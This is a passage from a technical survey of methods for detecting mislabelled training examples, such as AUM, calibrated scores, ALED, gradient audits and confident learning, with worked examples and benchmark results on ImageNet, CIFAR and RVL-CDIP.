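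Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, try to keep difficult examples apart from mislabelled ones by fitting the mixture to three measures at once:

- the share of an example's nearest neighbours, in the network's internal features, that carry a different label. The number of neighbours is the square root of the class size, so about 71 for a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images
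- the distance from the example to the nearest cluster centre, which the method computes without using the labels
- the EL2N score, which is the distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. It is averaged over the epochs and adjusted for differences between classes

For the truck picture, a single EL2N value would be 1.22, close to the maximum of 1.41. A correctly labelled but unusual picture with the same probabilities would get the same value, which is why Fang and colleagues add the other two measures. They tested the method on three image collections with 5 to 40% symmetric noise. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it found at least 98% of the wrong labels at the highest noise rate. Symmetric noise is the easiest case for the neighbour measure, because random labels seldom match the labels of similar pictures. When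 annotators confuse two similar classes, many of a picture's neighbours may have the same wrong label.

### Records of the whole training run

Instead of choosing one moment, a filter can use the entire course of training. The area under the margin (AUM) averages the margin, the network's output for the given label minus its highest output for any other class, over T checkpoints:

AUM(x, ỹ) = (1/T) × Σ_t [ f_t(x)_ỹ − max_{c≠ỹ} f_t(x)_c ]

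Suppose a wrong label has a margin of −0.7 at the first six of ten checkpoints and 0.9 at the last four, after the network has memorised it. Its AUM, the average margin over all ten checkpoints, is −0.06. A correct label with a margin of −0.2 at the first two checkpoints and 0.9 at the other eight has an AUM of 0.68. AUM therefore separates the two labels even though their final margins are identical.

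This method needs no additional training, only the outputs from each checkpoint. However, the longer training continues, the less the early checkpoints affect the average. If the same run continued to 40 checkpoints with margins of 0.9, the two averages would be 0.66 and 0.85, and ordinary variation in the final margins could more easily hide the difference. The method also can't be used by someone who has only the finished model and not its training history.

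Li and colleagues tested another record-based score, TracIn, which estimates how much a training step on an example would reduce the loss on that same example and sums this over the saved checkpoints. With five checkpoints, its AUC was 0.934 on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and 0.842 on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise. The loss after two epochs did better than the five-checkpoint sum in seven of the eight settings where they report both. This suggests that most of the information was in the early part of the record, at least in these experiments.

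### Calibrating the scoring model

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives a class a probability of 0.7, that class is correct 70% of the time. Fang and colleagues point out that training on corrupted labels worsens calibration. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two common ways to correct a trained model's probabilities. Platt scaling passes them through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters, while isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Both need a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not train on.

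*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* tests whether such corrections help a filter. The researchers used 19 text and tabular data sets labelled automatically by simple rules, such as treating a film review as positive if it contains "pleasant". Between 3 and 50% of the labels were wrong. The four scores were AUM, the loss, the average probability from models that had not trained on the example, and the share of such models that agreed with the label. For each score, they dropped between 10 and 90% of the data, trained a final classifier on the rest, and chose the best settings using a clean validation set. They judged the final classifier by its loss on clean test data.

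| Score | Isotonic regression: better / equal / worse | Platt scaling: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| AUM | 15 / 3 / 1 | 14 / 3 / 2 |
| Average probability | 12 / 3 / 4 | 14 / 2 / 3 |
| Share of models agreeing | 13 / 3 / 3 | 12 / 5 / 2 |
| Loss | 14 / 2 / 3 | 16 / 2 / 1 |

The table counts the data sets on which calibration improved the result, left it unchanged or worsened it. All eight improvements were statistically significant. Some were large. On Amazon reviews, for example, calibrating the AUM filter cut the test loss from 0.58 to 0.34, almost matching the 0.33 that a perfect filter achieved. On other data sets, such as one about tennis, calibration made no difference.

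Much of the benefit of calibration came from correcting a bias against rare classes. Classifiers tend to give rare classes probabilities that are too low, so uncalibrated filters dropped a disproportionate number of their examples. In a collection of text messages where 10% were spam, the five labels that uncalibrated AUM ranked as most suspicious were all "spam", and three were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages wrongly labelled as legitimate.

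These gains depended on a calibration set with clean labels. Dozens of examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. When the calibration set was as noisy as the training data, calibrated filters were neither significantly worse nor clearly better than uncalibrated ones.

Bayes' rule suggests why clean labels matter so much. Calibrating against them turns the given-label probability into an estimate of the clean probability, much as inverting the transition matrix does, whereas calibrating against noisy labels only improves the estimate of the given-label probability. With two classes, as in 15 of the 19 data sets, calibrating a single model cannot reverse the order of examples that share a label. It changes how labels of one class rank against labels of the other, a comparison for which one-sided errors make the raw score unreliable.

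The study used linear classifiers, which have far less capacity to memorise than deep networks. Calibration would not undo memorisation, because if a network gives both correct and wrong labels a probability of 0.99, calibration assigns them all the same new value.

### Using features instead of output probabilities

The density-ratio method of Chaudhry and colleagues, Adaptive Label Error Detection (ALED), avoids the output probabilities altogether. It has five steps:

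1. Take a network trained on the noisy labels and extract the features just before its output layer, often more than a thousand numbers per image.
2. Reduce them to a few numbers, using the direction that joins the averages of the two classes and some random directions.
3. Fit a Gaussian density to each class with a robust method that can tolerate outliers in up to half of the data, so that mislabelled examples have little influence on the fit.
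4. Repeat the random reduction and the fitting ten times and average the densities.
5. Flag a label if the density under the other class is more than twice the density under the given class.

Chaudhry and colleagues compared ALED with confident learning on four medical image collections with 5% of the labels flipped. Confident learning turns predicted probabilities into a list of suspected errors. The percentages below are for two of the collections, averaged over three trials with the DenseNet network.

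| Images and starting point | Confident learning: recall | Confident learning: precision | ALED: recall | ALED: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pretrained | 42.3 | 94.2 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Chest X-rays, from scratch | 67.1 | 95.8 | 89.6 | 56.8 |
| Blood cells, pretrained | 28.9 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| Blood cells, from scratch | 43.8 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 77.5 |

With pretrained networks, ALED found two to three times as many wrong labels, but with somewhat lower precision. With networks trained from scratch, precision fell much further, and on the chest X-rays nearly half of the labels ALED flagged were correct. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that features from small, noisy data sets are less likely to form the bell-shaped clusters that ALED assumes. Every method did badly on a breast ultrasound collection with only 546 training images, where ALED with a pretrained DenseNet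 found 7% of the wrong labels.

The comparison may overstate ALED's advantage over confident learning. Chaudhry and colleagues trained one network per trial and applied the detection methods to it. They did not mention cross-validation, although confident learning depends on out-of-sample probabilities. If they gave it in-sample probabilities, memorisation would explain part of its low recall. They also found that the two methods often ranked labels about equally well, so much of ALED's advantage came from its cutoff for flagging labels.

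The threshold is easy to set. With 5% of the labels wrong in each class, the break-even density ratio is 19, far above ALED's setting of 2. But on the chest X-rays, raising the threshold from 1 to 50 only lowered recall from 88% to 84% and raised precision from 83% to 87%, so most density ratios must have been either very small or very large. A larger obstacle is that ALED handles only two classes, which means a problem with ten classes requires several separate runs.

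### Using gradients after memorisation

Sometimes only the finished model and its training data are available. For this case Li and colleagues propose the label-swap audit, which examines the gradient of each example's loss. The gradient lists how a training step on that example would change each of the network's weights. If p is the given-label probability, it has the form

∇ loss = −(1 − p) × ∇φ

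where φ compares the network's output for the given label with a weighted average of its outputs for the other classes. Memorisation drives 1 − p towards zero and so shrinks the whole gradient, but dividing the gradient by its total size cancels that factor and leaves its pattern intact.

The audit uses this pattern as follows:

1. For each example, compute the gradient for selected weights in the last four blocks of the network. Take absolute values and divide by their sum. The result, called the allocation, shows where the example would change the network but not by how much.
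2. Average the allocations of all examples with the same given label, which gives one typical pattern per class.
3. Find the other class whose typical pattern the example's allocation resembles most.
4. Recompute the allocation as if the example carried that class as its label.
5. Flag the example if the new allocation fits the new class better than the old allocation fits the given one. Each fit is the similarity to the label's own class pattern minus the similarity to the closest other pattern.

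An allocation depends on both the picture and the label. For a truck labelled "automobile", it combines the model's internal activity on a truck picture with the error signal for "automobile", so it matches neither class well. When the audit changes the label to "truck", both parts match those of a typical truck.

Li and colleagues tested the audit on 22 combinations of image data, noise and network after the networks had fitted almost all the wrong labels. The audit's mean AUC was 0.949, compared with 0.73 to 0.89 for the other scores that use only the final model. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels and on CIFAR-100N, it flagged 31 to 72% of the wrong labels, and 94 to 98% of its flags were correct.

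The audit ranked labels about as well as confident learning with four-fold cross-validation. Its mean AUC over 11 settings was 0.958, against 0.969 for confident learning, and the difference was not statistically significant. The audit's flags were more precise (0.94 against 0.85), but it found fewer of the wrong labels in most settings. On clean CIFAR-100 it flagged 1.0% of the examples, while confident learning flagged 4.6%. The audit was clearly better when labels had been changed to one similar class, with an AUC of 0.935 on CIFAR-100 against 0.691 for cross-validated probabilities.

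Auditing all 50,000 examples took 146 seconds, roughly nine times as fast as confident learning, which took about 23 minutes. Auditing 5,000 examples took 14 seconds. Neither audit time includes the half-hour it took to train the model under audit. Someone who can still train a model may do as well without the audit, since the plain loss after two epochs had a higher AUC than the audit of the final model on CIFAR-100N and on all the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10N.

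The audit works less well on text. Its mean AUC over nine combinations of language model and data set was 0.723. The other scores computed from the final model were close to guessing, at 0.53 to 0.58, while TracIn, which uses saved checkpoints, reached 0.760. On a version of AG News with 37% wrong labels, the audit of a RoBERTa model flagged only about 1% of the examples.

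## Deciding which labels to drop and how many

A list of labels sorted from most to least suspicious becomes a filter once someone decides where to stop dropping. That depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let a be the cost of keeping a wrong label, b the cost of dropping a correct one, and c the correctness probability of a particular label. Keeping the label costs a(1 − c) on average, because it is wrong with probability 1 − c. Dropping it costs bc on average. Dropping is therefore the cheaper choice when

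c < a / (a + b)

If dropping a correct example and keeping a wrong label do equal harm, the filter should drop every label that is more likely to be wrong than right. If dropping a correct example does three times as much harm, the filter should drop only labels with a correctness probability below 0.25. Brodley and Friedl's advice to use the cautious consensus filter when data are scarce fits this rule, because losing a correct example does more harm in a small data set.

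The harm from wrongly dropping or keeping a label is hard to measure because it depends on the effect on a final model that has not been trained yet. It also differs between examples. Dropping one of a thousand similar side views of automobiles does almost no harm, but dropping one of the few trucks photographed from above may do a lot. The experiments in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* avoided this problem by using clean validation data to choose how much to drop.

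### Why a single cut on the score does not work

A filter that uses the given-label probability sees the score s = p(ỹ|x) and not c. With two classes and fixed flip rates, one can work out which score corresponds to a given c. Suppose annotators give a label to a share h of the examples that belong to its class and to a share f of those that don't. If p is the clean probability of the labelled class, correct labelling contributes hp to the score and mistaken labelling contributes f(1 − p). Write τ for the break-even value a/(a + b). At break-even, hp = τs and f(1 − p) = (1 − τ)s. Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, the break-even score is

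s = 1 / [τ/h + (1 − τ)/f]

In the earlier transition matrix, annotators mislabel 10% of automobiles and 30% of trucks. For the label "automobile", h is 0.9 and f is 0.3. For "truck", h is 0.7 and f is 0.1.

| Costs a : b | Drop if c is below | Cut on the score for "automobile" | Cut on the score for "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

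No single cut suits both labels at any of these cost ratios. A cut at 0.30 would never drop an "automobile" label, because annotators give that label to at least 30% of pictures of any kind. The same cut would drop "truck" labels with up to a 78% chance of being correct. The right cut also falls as the number of classes grows, as shown earlier for symmetric noise.

Class imbalance lowers the scores of rare labels even when the model is perfect. Suppose 90% of the pictures in a data set show automobiles and 10% show trucks, and annotators flip 5% of the labels in each direction. A picture too blurred to give any information has a 0.1 probability of really showing a truck. If its label is "truck", its score is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, so a cutoff of 0.2 would drop it, even though the label is correct with probability 0.095/0.14 = 0.68.

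The bias of real classifiers against rare classes, described in the previous section, often makes this worse. In an artificial data set from *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, one class made up 90% of the examples and each class had five wrong labels. The ten examples with the lowest uncalibrated scores were all in the smaller class, so a filter that dropped them would have missed every error in the larger one.

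Overconfidence also moves scores across a fixed cut. If a two-class model's log-odds are three times too large, a label that should score 0.35 scores 0.14, and a cut at 0.2 drops it instead of keeping it. When the model is overconfident about one class only, it scores labels of the other classes too low, so the cut drops too many of them.

### Confident learning, step by step

Confident learning (Northcutt and colleagues) replaces the single cut with a threshold for each class and also estimates how many labels are wrong. It assumes class-conditional noise and needs only the given labels and a table of out-of-sample probabilities. Below, p̂_j(x) is the predicted probability of label j for example x, n is the number of examples, and n_j is the number of examples labelled j.

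1. Compute a threshold for each class, the average given-label probability of the examples that carry its label:

 t_j = (1/n_j) × Σ p̂_j(x), summed over the examples x labelled j

2. Guess the true class of each example. A class j qualifies if p̂_j(x) ≥ t_j. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one. If none does, leave the example out of the count.

3. Count the examples with given label i and guessed class j. The resulting table C is the confident joint. Entries on its diagonal count labels that look correct, and the others count suspected errors.

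4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples that carry that label, then divide by n:

 Q_ij = (n_i / n) × C_ij / Σ_k C_ik

5. Drop the suspect labels by one of the rules below, and train the final model with a weight for each class.

The table Q estimates the joint distribution of given and true labels. Its rows are given labels and its columns are true labels, the reverse of the transition matrix T. The sum of column j estimates the share of examples whose true class is j. Dividing each entry in the column by that sum gives the estimated flip rates.

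Per-class thresholds adapt to imbalance and to overconfidence in particular classes. If the model gives low probabilities to all "truck" labels, the truck threshold is also low, so a picture needs a lower probability to count as a truck. An example with nearly even probabilities over all the classes usually reaches no threshold and stays in the data, which protects many unusual pictures. The thresholds don't help if the network has memorised its labels and the probabilities are not out-of-sample, because every threshold is then close to 1 and almost no label looks wrong.

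When several classes reach their thresholds, the formula in the paper picks the most probable of those classes. But the paper's pseudocode and the code in Cleanlab's *count*, the reference page for the package's counting functions, pick the most probable class overall, even if its probability is below its own threshold.

Northcutt and colleagues compare five rules for choosing the labels to drop:

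- Disagreement: drop every example whose most probable class differs from its label. This is Brodley and Friedl's rule and serves as the baseline.
- Confident joint: drop the examples that step 3 counted off the diagonal.
- Prune by class: for each label i, add up the off-diagonal entries in row i of Q and multiply by n. Drop that many examples labelled i, starting with the lowest given-label probabilities. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* calls this number the class's "error budget".
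- Prune by noise rate: for each pair of different classes i and j, drop n × Q_ij examples labelled i, starting with the largest margins p̂_j(x) − p̂_i(x).
- Both: drop an example only if the previous two rules would both drop it.

The truck picture labelled "automobile" has probabilities of 0.85 for truck and 0.12 for automobile, so its margin is 0.73. An automobile photographed from an odd angle might also get 0.12 for "automobile", but with no other class above 0.15, so its margin would be at most 0.03. Pruning by class ranks the two pictures as equally suspicious, whereas pruning by noise rate ranks the mislabelled truck as much more suspicious.

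The paper defaults to the confident-joint rule, but the package defaults to pruning by noise rate, according to Cleanlab's *filter*, the reference page for its pruning functions. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, the F1 scores of the four rules other than disagreement were within three points of one another. The package doesn't take the costs a and b as inputs. Someone worried about losing too many examples can lower the frac_noise setting, which shrinks all the off-diagonal estimates by the same factor, so a value of 0.5 roughly halves the number dropped. Another setting controls the minimum number of examples left in each class, which is one by default.

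Dropping labels can distort the balance between classes, so the last step gives each remaining example labelled i the weight

w_i = (estimated share of examples whose true class is i) / Q_ii

Each example of class i that remains after filtering gets a weight of 1 divided by the estimated probability that annotators label a member of class i correctly. If they label 80% of trucks correctly, each remaining truck gets a weight of 1.25 to make up for the trucks that the filter removed.

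### A worked example

A data set contains four items labelled "cat" and four labelled "dog". The model's out-of-sample probabilities for the two classes add up to 1.

| Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Guessed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat |
| cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | cat |
| cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | cat |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.8 | dog |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | dog |
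| dog | 0.4 | 0.6 | none |
| dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |

The cat threshold is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65, and the dog threshold is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4)/4 = 0.70. The fourth item has a dog probability of 0.8, which reaches 0.70, so the algorithm counts it as a dog with the label "cat". The last two items reach neither threshold. With the given labels as rows, the confident joint is

C = [[3, 1], [0, 2]]

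and two items remain uncounted. Confident learning flags one label. Simple disagreement flags two, because it also rejects the last item, for which cat is slightly more probable than dog.

Scaling turns the second row from [0, 2] into [0, 4], so the method assumes that the two uncounted dogs are correctly labelled, like the two it counted. Dividing by 8 gives

Q = [[0.375, 0.125], [0, 0.5]]

The estimated error rate is therefore 12.5%, or one label in eight. Pruning by class and pruning by noise rate both drop the "cat" label with a cat probability of 0.2. The estimated true shares are 3/8 cats and 5/8 dogs, which gives weights of 0.375/0.375 = 1 for cats and 0.625/0.5 = 1.25 for dogs. After the drop, the data contain three cats with a total weight of 3 and four dogs with a total weight of 5.

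In this example, confident learning flags fewer labels than disagreement, but it can also flag more. In ImageNet's training set, Northcutt and colleagues' confident joint counted 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles, while disagreement counted 494. This can happen because each class has its own threshold. Suppose an image labelled "projectile" has probabilities of 0.40 for projectile and 0.35 for missile, and the thresholds are 0.45 and 0.30. Only missile reaches its threshold, so the algorithm flags the label even though projectile has the highest probability.

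Dropping images is the wrong remedy for some of the largest off-diagonal entries for ImageNet. The method counted 433 images from "missile" to "projectile" and 417 between two separate classes that are both called "maillot". Merging such classes, or defining them better, would make more sense than discarding hundreds of images whose labels are arguably right.

### When confident learning is exact

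Northcutt and colleagues prove that the counts are exactly right under certain conditions. Theorem 1 has three:

- The predicted probabilities are "ideal", meaning that p̂_j(x) equals the probability that annotators give label j to members of x's true class.
- In every true class, the correct label is the most common one.
- Every label is more common on its own class than on any other class.

The algorithm then puts each example in the correct cell of the confident joint, so it finds every label error and flags no correct labels. The table Q equals the true joint distribution except for rounding.

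The data set of 1,000 automobiles and 1,000 trucks illustrates the proof. An ideal model gives the label "automobile" a probability of 0.90 for every automobile and 0.30 for every truck. Of the 1,200 examples labelled "automobile", 900 are automobiles and 300 are trucks, so the threshold is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75, which automobiles reach and trucks do not. The truck threshold is 0.625, which trucks reach with 0.70 and automobiles miss with 0.10. The confident joint is therefore [[900, 300], [100, 700]], which is correct. In general, a class's threshold is a weighted average of the rates at which the various true classes receive its label. The class's own members have the highest of these rates, so they always reach the threshold. If members of another class also reach it, the second condition ensures that the most probable class is the true one.

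Simple disagreement also finds every error under these conditions, as Northcutt and colleagues point out, so Theorem 1 gives no reason to prefer the thresholds. The thresholds do better when the model is biased towards or against a class. For example, if the model multiplies every truck probability by 0.4, trucks get 0.28 for "truck" and 0.30 for "automobile". The model now predicts "automobile" for every image, so disagreement flags all 800 "truck" labels, 700 of which are correct, and misses all 300 wrong "automobile" labels. The truck threshold shrinks by the same factor, to 0.25, so the confident joint stays exact. A corollary extends this to any shift and any rescaling of a class's probabilities, provided that no example reaches two thresholds. The rescaling factor must also be positive, because a negative one would reverse the comparison with the threshold, but the corollary does not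 state this condition.

Theorem 2 allows a different error for every example and class. It still requires that every label be most common on its own class and that no example reach two thresholds. Each error must also be random and small enough that, after allowing for the average error in that class, the probability stays on the same side of its threshold as the ideal value. In the automobile and truck data, with errors that average zero, a truck's probability for "truck" must differ from 0.70 by less than 0.075. Under these conditions, the counts are exact for a very large data set, where the errors average out.

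This second theorem assumes most of what it proves, because the algorithm uses the probabilities only to check which thresholds they reach, and the condition on the errors guarantees that every check is correct. The theorem explains why confident learning tolerates inaccurate probabilities, but users can't determine from it whether a particular model is accurate enough.

### What the "ideal" condition rules out

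The ideal condition requires every member of a true class to have the same probabilities. All automobiles must get 0.90 for "automobile", whether the photograph is sharp or blurred. But under a perfect model of the recorded labels, a picture that is equally likely to show an automobile or a truck would have a probability of 0.60, which the condition does not allow. The condition can therefore hold only if the classes do not overlap.

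Northcutt, Wu and Chuang, in *Learning with Confident Examples*, made this explicit for Rank Pruning, a two-class forerunner of confident learning. There, "ideal" means both that the model predicts the recorded labels perfectly and that every example's class is certain from its features. They also worked out what happens otherwise. Let q be the share of examples above the threshold for class 1 that really belong to class 0. With flip rates γ₁ for class 1 and γ₀ for class 0, and plenty of data, the method estimates γ₁ as

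γ₁ + q × (1 − γ₁ − γ₀)

The estimate is never too low, and overlap makes it too high. If both flip rates are 20% and q is 10%, the estimate is 26%. On MNIST digits with no added errors, Rank Pruning used a logistic regression to separate one digit from the rest and estimated, on average, that 4.8% of the digit's images had lost their label.

Without overlap, every label's probability of being correct is 0 or 1, and the costs a and b don't affect which labels to drop. The theorems therefore don't cover the ambiguous examples, where the costs matter. Adding a few blurred pictures to the 2,000 clear ones hardly changes the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.625. Confident learning then drops an "automobile" label when the model's probability for "truck" is at least 0.625, which means its probability for "automobile" is at most 0.375. It drops a "truck" label when the probability for "truck" is at most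 0.25. By Bayes' rule, an "automobile" label at its cutoff is 30% likely to be correct, and a "truck" label at its cutoff is 70% likely to be correct. Even with a perfect model of the recorded labels, the method would therefore keep an "automobile" label that is 65% likely to be wrong and drop a "truck" label that is 65% likely to be right.

Northcutt and colleagues' estimates of the joint distribution were fairly close when they tested them by adding class-conditional errors to CIFAR-10. With 20% or 40% of the labels wrong, the root-mean-square error of an entry in Q was 0.004 to 0.005, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for a table based on disagreement. But at 40% noise the 90 off-diagonal entries average only about 0.0044, so errors of this size can hide rare confusions, though the most frequent ones remain visible. With 70% of the labels wrong, the error rose to between 0.010 and 0.017.

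### Finding errors and counting them

The number of labels that a filter flags also serves as an estimate of how many are wrong. Suppose a share ρ of n labels is wrong and the filter flags F labels, of which H are wrong. Its precision is H/F and its recall is H/(ρn). Writing H in both ways gives

F × precision = ρn × recall

and dividing by n and by the precision gives the identity of Li and colleagues from the first section:

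share flagged = ρ × recall / precision

The estimate is right when the number of correct labels the filter flags equals the number of wrong labels it misses, which makes precision and recall equal. It is too low when the filter is precise but misses many errors, and too high when the filter finds nearly all the errors but also flags many correct labels.

MathWorks' software tutorial *Identify Noisy Labels Using Confident Learning* gives a small example that anyone can recompute. It classifies signals from a simulated pump as showing no fault, a leak, a blockage or a bearing fault, and 46 of its 353 training labels are wrong. The confident joint flags 48 labels, of which 32 are wrong. The table compares this result with two of Li and colleagues' tests of confident learning. Recall in their rows is calculated from the identity.

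| Data | Labels wrong | Labels flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump signals | 13.0% | 13.6% | 67% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority label | 8.3% | 5.8% | 92% | 64% |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 19.8% | 46% | 48% |

On CIFAR-10N, the probabilities rank wrong and correct labels almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but the count of wrong labels is 30% too low. On Food-101N, the ranking is worse. More than half of the labels the filter flags are correct, and it misses more than half of the wrong ones. The percentage of labels it flags is still within a point of the percentage that are wrong, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. A user who compared only these percentages would have no reason to suspect the filter.

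Scaling the confident joint can also change the count substantially. In the pump data, 95 of the 353 examples reach no threshold. Scaling treats them like the counted ones, which raises the estimated number of errors from 48 to 65, when the true number is 46. Scaling also changes the weights. Annotation errors in the tutorial leave 80% of the fault-free pumps correctly labelled, so the correct weight is 1.25, but the scaled table gives 1.41. However, the unscaled count is sometimes too low, according to Cleanlab's reference page, which suggests the scaled count for data with fewer than four classes.

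The largest miscount on real errors comes from scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* applied confident learning to the benchmark's 40,000 test pages, where a review had judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or unsure. Confident learning estimated between 2.0 and 6.0%, depending on the model. A filter that dropped that many pages could find at most 17 to 51% of these labels, even if every page it dropped had one. The formula for Rank Pruning predicts overestimates, so its assumptions cannot hold here. A likely reason is that many errors follow patterns that the models learned from the training labels.

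An accurate count does not settle how many labels to drop, either. When the tutorial ranks its 48 flagged pump labels by margin, 19 of the first 20 are wrong, but only 13 of the other 28 are. Under the cost rule, dropping more labels is worthwhile as long as the next ones are wrong with a probability above b/(a + b). If losing a correct example is as harmful as keeping a wrong label, that threshold is 50%, and dropping the last 28 labels, of which 46% are wrong, does about as much harm as good. If losing a correct example is three times as harmful, the threshold is 75%, and stopping after about 20 is better. Recall is then only 41%, and the number dropped is less than half the number of wrong labels.

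People who need a reliable error rate can check two random samples by hand, one from the flagged labels and one from the rest. If the filter flags a share g of the data, and m is the error rate among the labels that it keeps, then

ρ = g × precision + (1 − g) × m

In the first section's example, the filter dropped 500 of 2,000 labels with a precision of 60%, and 100 of the remaining 1,500 labels were wrong. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.20, the true error rate. Most of the reviewing effort should go to the labels the filter keeps, because they make up most of the data and their error rate, m, is hard to estimate from a small sample. A sample of 100 would contain only about seven wrong labels, so the estimate of m would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

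## How well the scores find wrong labels

Researchers can measure a filter's precision and recall exactly if they add the wrong labels themselves. In a study published in 2021, Northcutt and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, switching 20% or 40% of the training labels according to a random transition matrix. They scored every label with four-fold cross-validation. In some runs they spread the errors over all pairs of classes, and in others they ruled out 60% of the possible confusions, which concentrated the errors in the remaining pairs. The table gives their results for the filter that drops every example off the diagonal of the confident joint. Each row averages ten trials.

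| Labels wrong | Class pairs with errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all | 67% | 86% |
| 20% | 40% of them | 70% | 88% |
| 40% | all | 78% | 91% |
| 40% | 40% of them | 77% | 84% |

In the first row, 10,000 of the 50,000 training images have wrong labels, and the filter drops 8,600 of those labels along with about 4,200 correct ones. This lowers the error rate from 20% to just under 4%. Precision is higher at 40% noise, partly because wrong labels are more common. A filter that dropped examples at random would have a precision of 20% in the first row and 40% in the third. The filter also drops a larger share of the correct labels at 40% noise, 17% compared with 11% in the first row.

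In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) compared confident learning with two other filters, area under the margin and TopoFilter, on the aerial and satellite image collections UCMerced and EuroSAT. TopoFilter uses the network's internal features to keep the largest connected cluster of examples in each class and drop examples whose neighbours mostly carry other labels. The researchers added uniform errors or one of two kinds of class-dependent errors at rates of 10, 30, 50 and 70%, and ran each of the 24 resulting settings three times with a ResNet-18 network.

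Confident learning had the lowest recall of the three methods in 23 of the 24 settings and left the most wrong labels behind in 22. Yet it gave the most accurate estimate of the overall error rate in 12 settings, more than either of the other methods. This was possible because its precision and recall were close to each other, so the wrong labels it missed and the correct labels it flagged roughly cancelled out in the count. The estimates had an average relative error of 6.4% on UCMerced and 24.2% on EuroSAT.

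All three filters worked well when errors were uncommon. With 10% of the labels wrong, at most 1.8% of the remaining labels were wrong after filtering, and with 30% wrong, at most 11.3% were. On EuroSAT, when 70% of the labels were wrong and the errors fell on a few pairs of classes, none of the filters lowered the error rate.

The errors added in these tests depend only on the true class, which favours confident learning because the method assumes errors of this kind.

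### What people found in flagged ImageNet images

Northcutt and colleagues also tested confident learning on real data, the ImageNet training set. People reviewed a random sample of 500 flagged images and found something wrong in 58% of them.

The researchers call these cases "issues" because only some of them are label errors. Others are pictures that show objects from several classes, and others are caused by the list of classes itself. For example, ImageNet has separate classes called "corn" and "ear", and the confident joint counted 410 images labelled "corn" as ears. The label "corn" is hardly wrong if the picture shows an ear of corn. The method also counted 416 images labelled "horned viper" as sidewinders. Some of those may well be real errors, since Volkov and colleagues needed a biologist's help to tell the two snakes apart.

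The 58% is therefore an upper limit on the filter's precision for true label errors. Nobody checked the images that the filter did not flag, so recall is unknown and the 58% cannot be compared with the rate among those images. Reviewers might find an issue in many randomly chosen images too, since about a third of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class and about 12% have a wrong label.

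Guo has a base rate because the new annotations cover the whole validation set. Using 103 classifiers, he found that the fewer images a test of this kind selects, the larger the share with wrong labels, roughly following a single curve. A curve fitted to one family of models predicted the results for two other families with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. On new data, it underestimated the share of wrong labels among the images selected by the strictest tests. For the images in ImageNet-V2, a separate test set, that all 66 supervised classifiers misclassify, the curve predicted that 46% would have wrong labels, but human relabelling found 67%.

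### The audit of 400,000 scanned pages

To measure recall on real errors, someone has to check the labels that the filter keeps. Larson and Leach had this done for all of RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of documents that tobacco companies had to release in litigation. The benchmark has 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and résumé.

The benchmark's creators never published definitions of the categories, so the auditors first read 1,000 pages from each and wrote their own. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years going through the pages in batches of 1,000. They judged whether each page met the criteria for its category, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead re-examined every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. On 1,500 pages that several people judged, their agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and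 1 is perfect.

The overall error rate of 10.5% has three parts:

- 5.2% of the pages fit none of the 16 categories
- 3.8% belong in a different category
- 1.5% fit two or more categories, including the one on record

Larson and Leach were still unsure about a further 1.0% of the labels. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Another team might draw the line between letters and memos elsewhere and get a different total. Given how the checking worked, though, Larson and Leach think they are more likely to have missed errors than to have counted correct labels as wrong.

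They then tested confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, of which 4,719 (11.8%) had a wrong or unsure label. The scores came from eleven models, each trained three times on the original training labels. Some models read the page image, some the text and some both. They ran confident learning with the default settings of the cleanlab package. The table gives the range across the eleven models.

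| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, default settings | 40–57% | 10–23% |
| Predicted category differs from the label | 38–53% | 24–38% |
| The 4,719 lowest scores | 35–40% | 35–40% |

By default, confident learning estimated the error rate at 2.0 to 6.0%, which is far too low, and found less than a quarter of the wrong or unsure labels. The plain disagreement rule of Brodley and Friedl found more, with only slightly lower precision. In the last row, the filter had the correct number of errors in advance but still missed at least 60% of them, so a better cutoff would not have solved the problem. Its ranking was still far better than chance, which would have found 11.8% of the errors.

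LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models, was the worst at finding errors with confident learning. It matched the original label on 94.8% of the test pages but flagged only 10.5% of the wrong labels.

### Did the models learn the errors?

Larson and Leach attribute the low recall to systematic labelling errors that the models learned from the training pages. Where the review found a correct category, 84% of the pages wrongly labelled as letters are memos, and 87% of those wrongly labelled as invoices are budgets.

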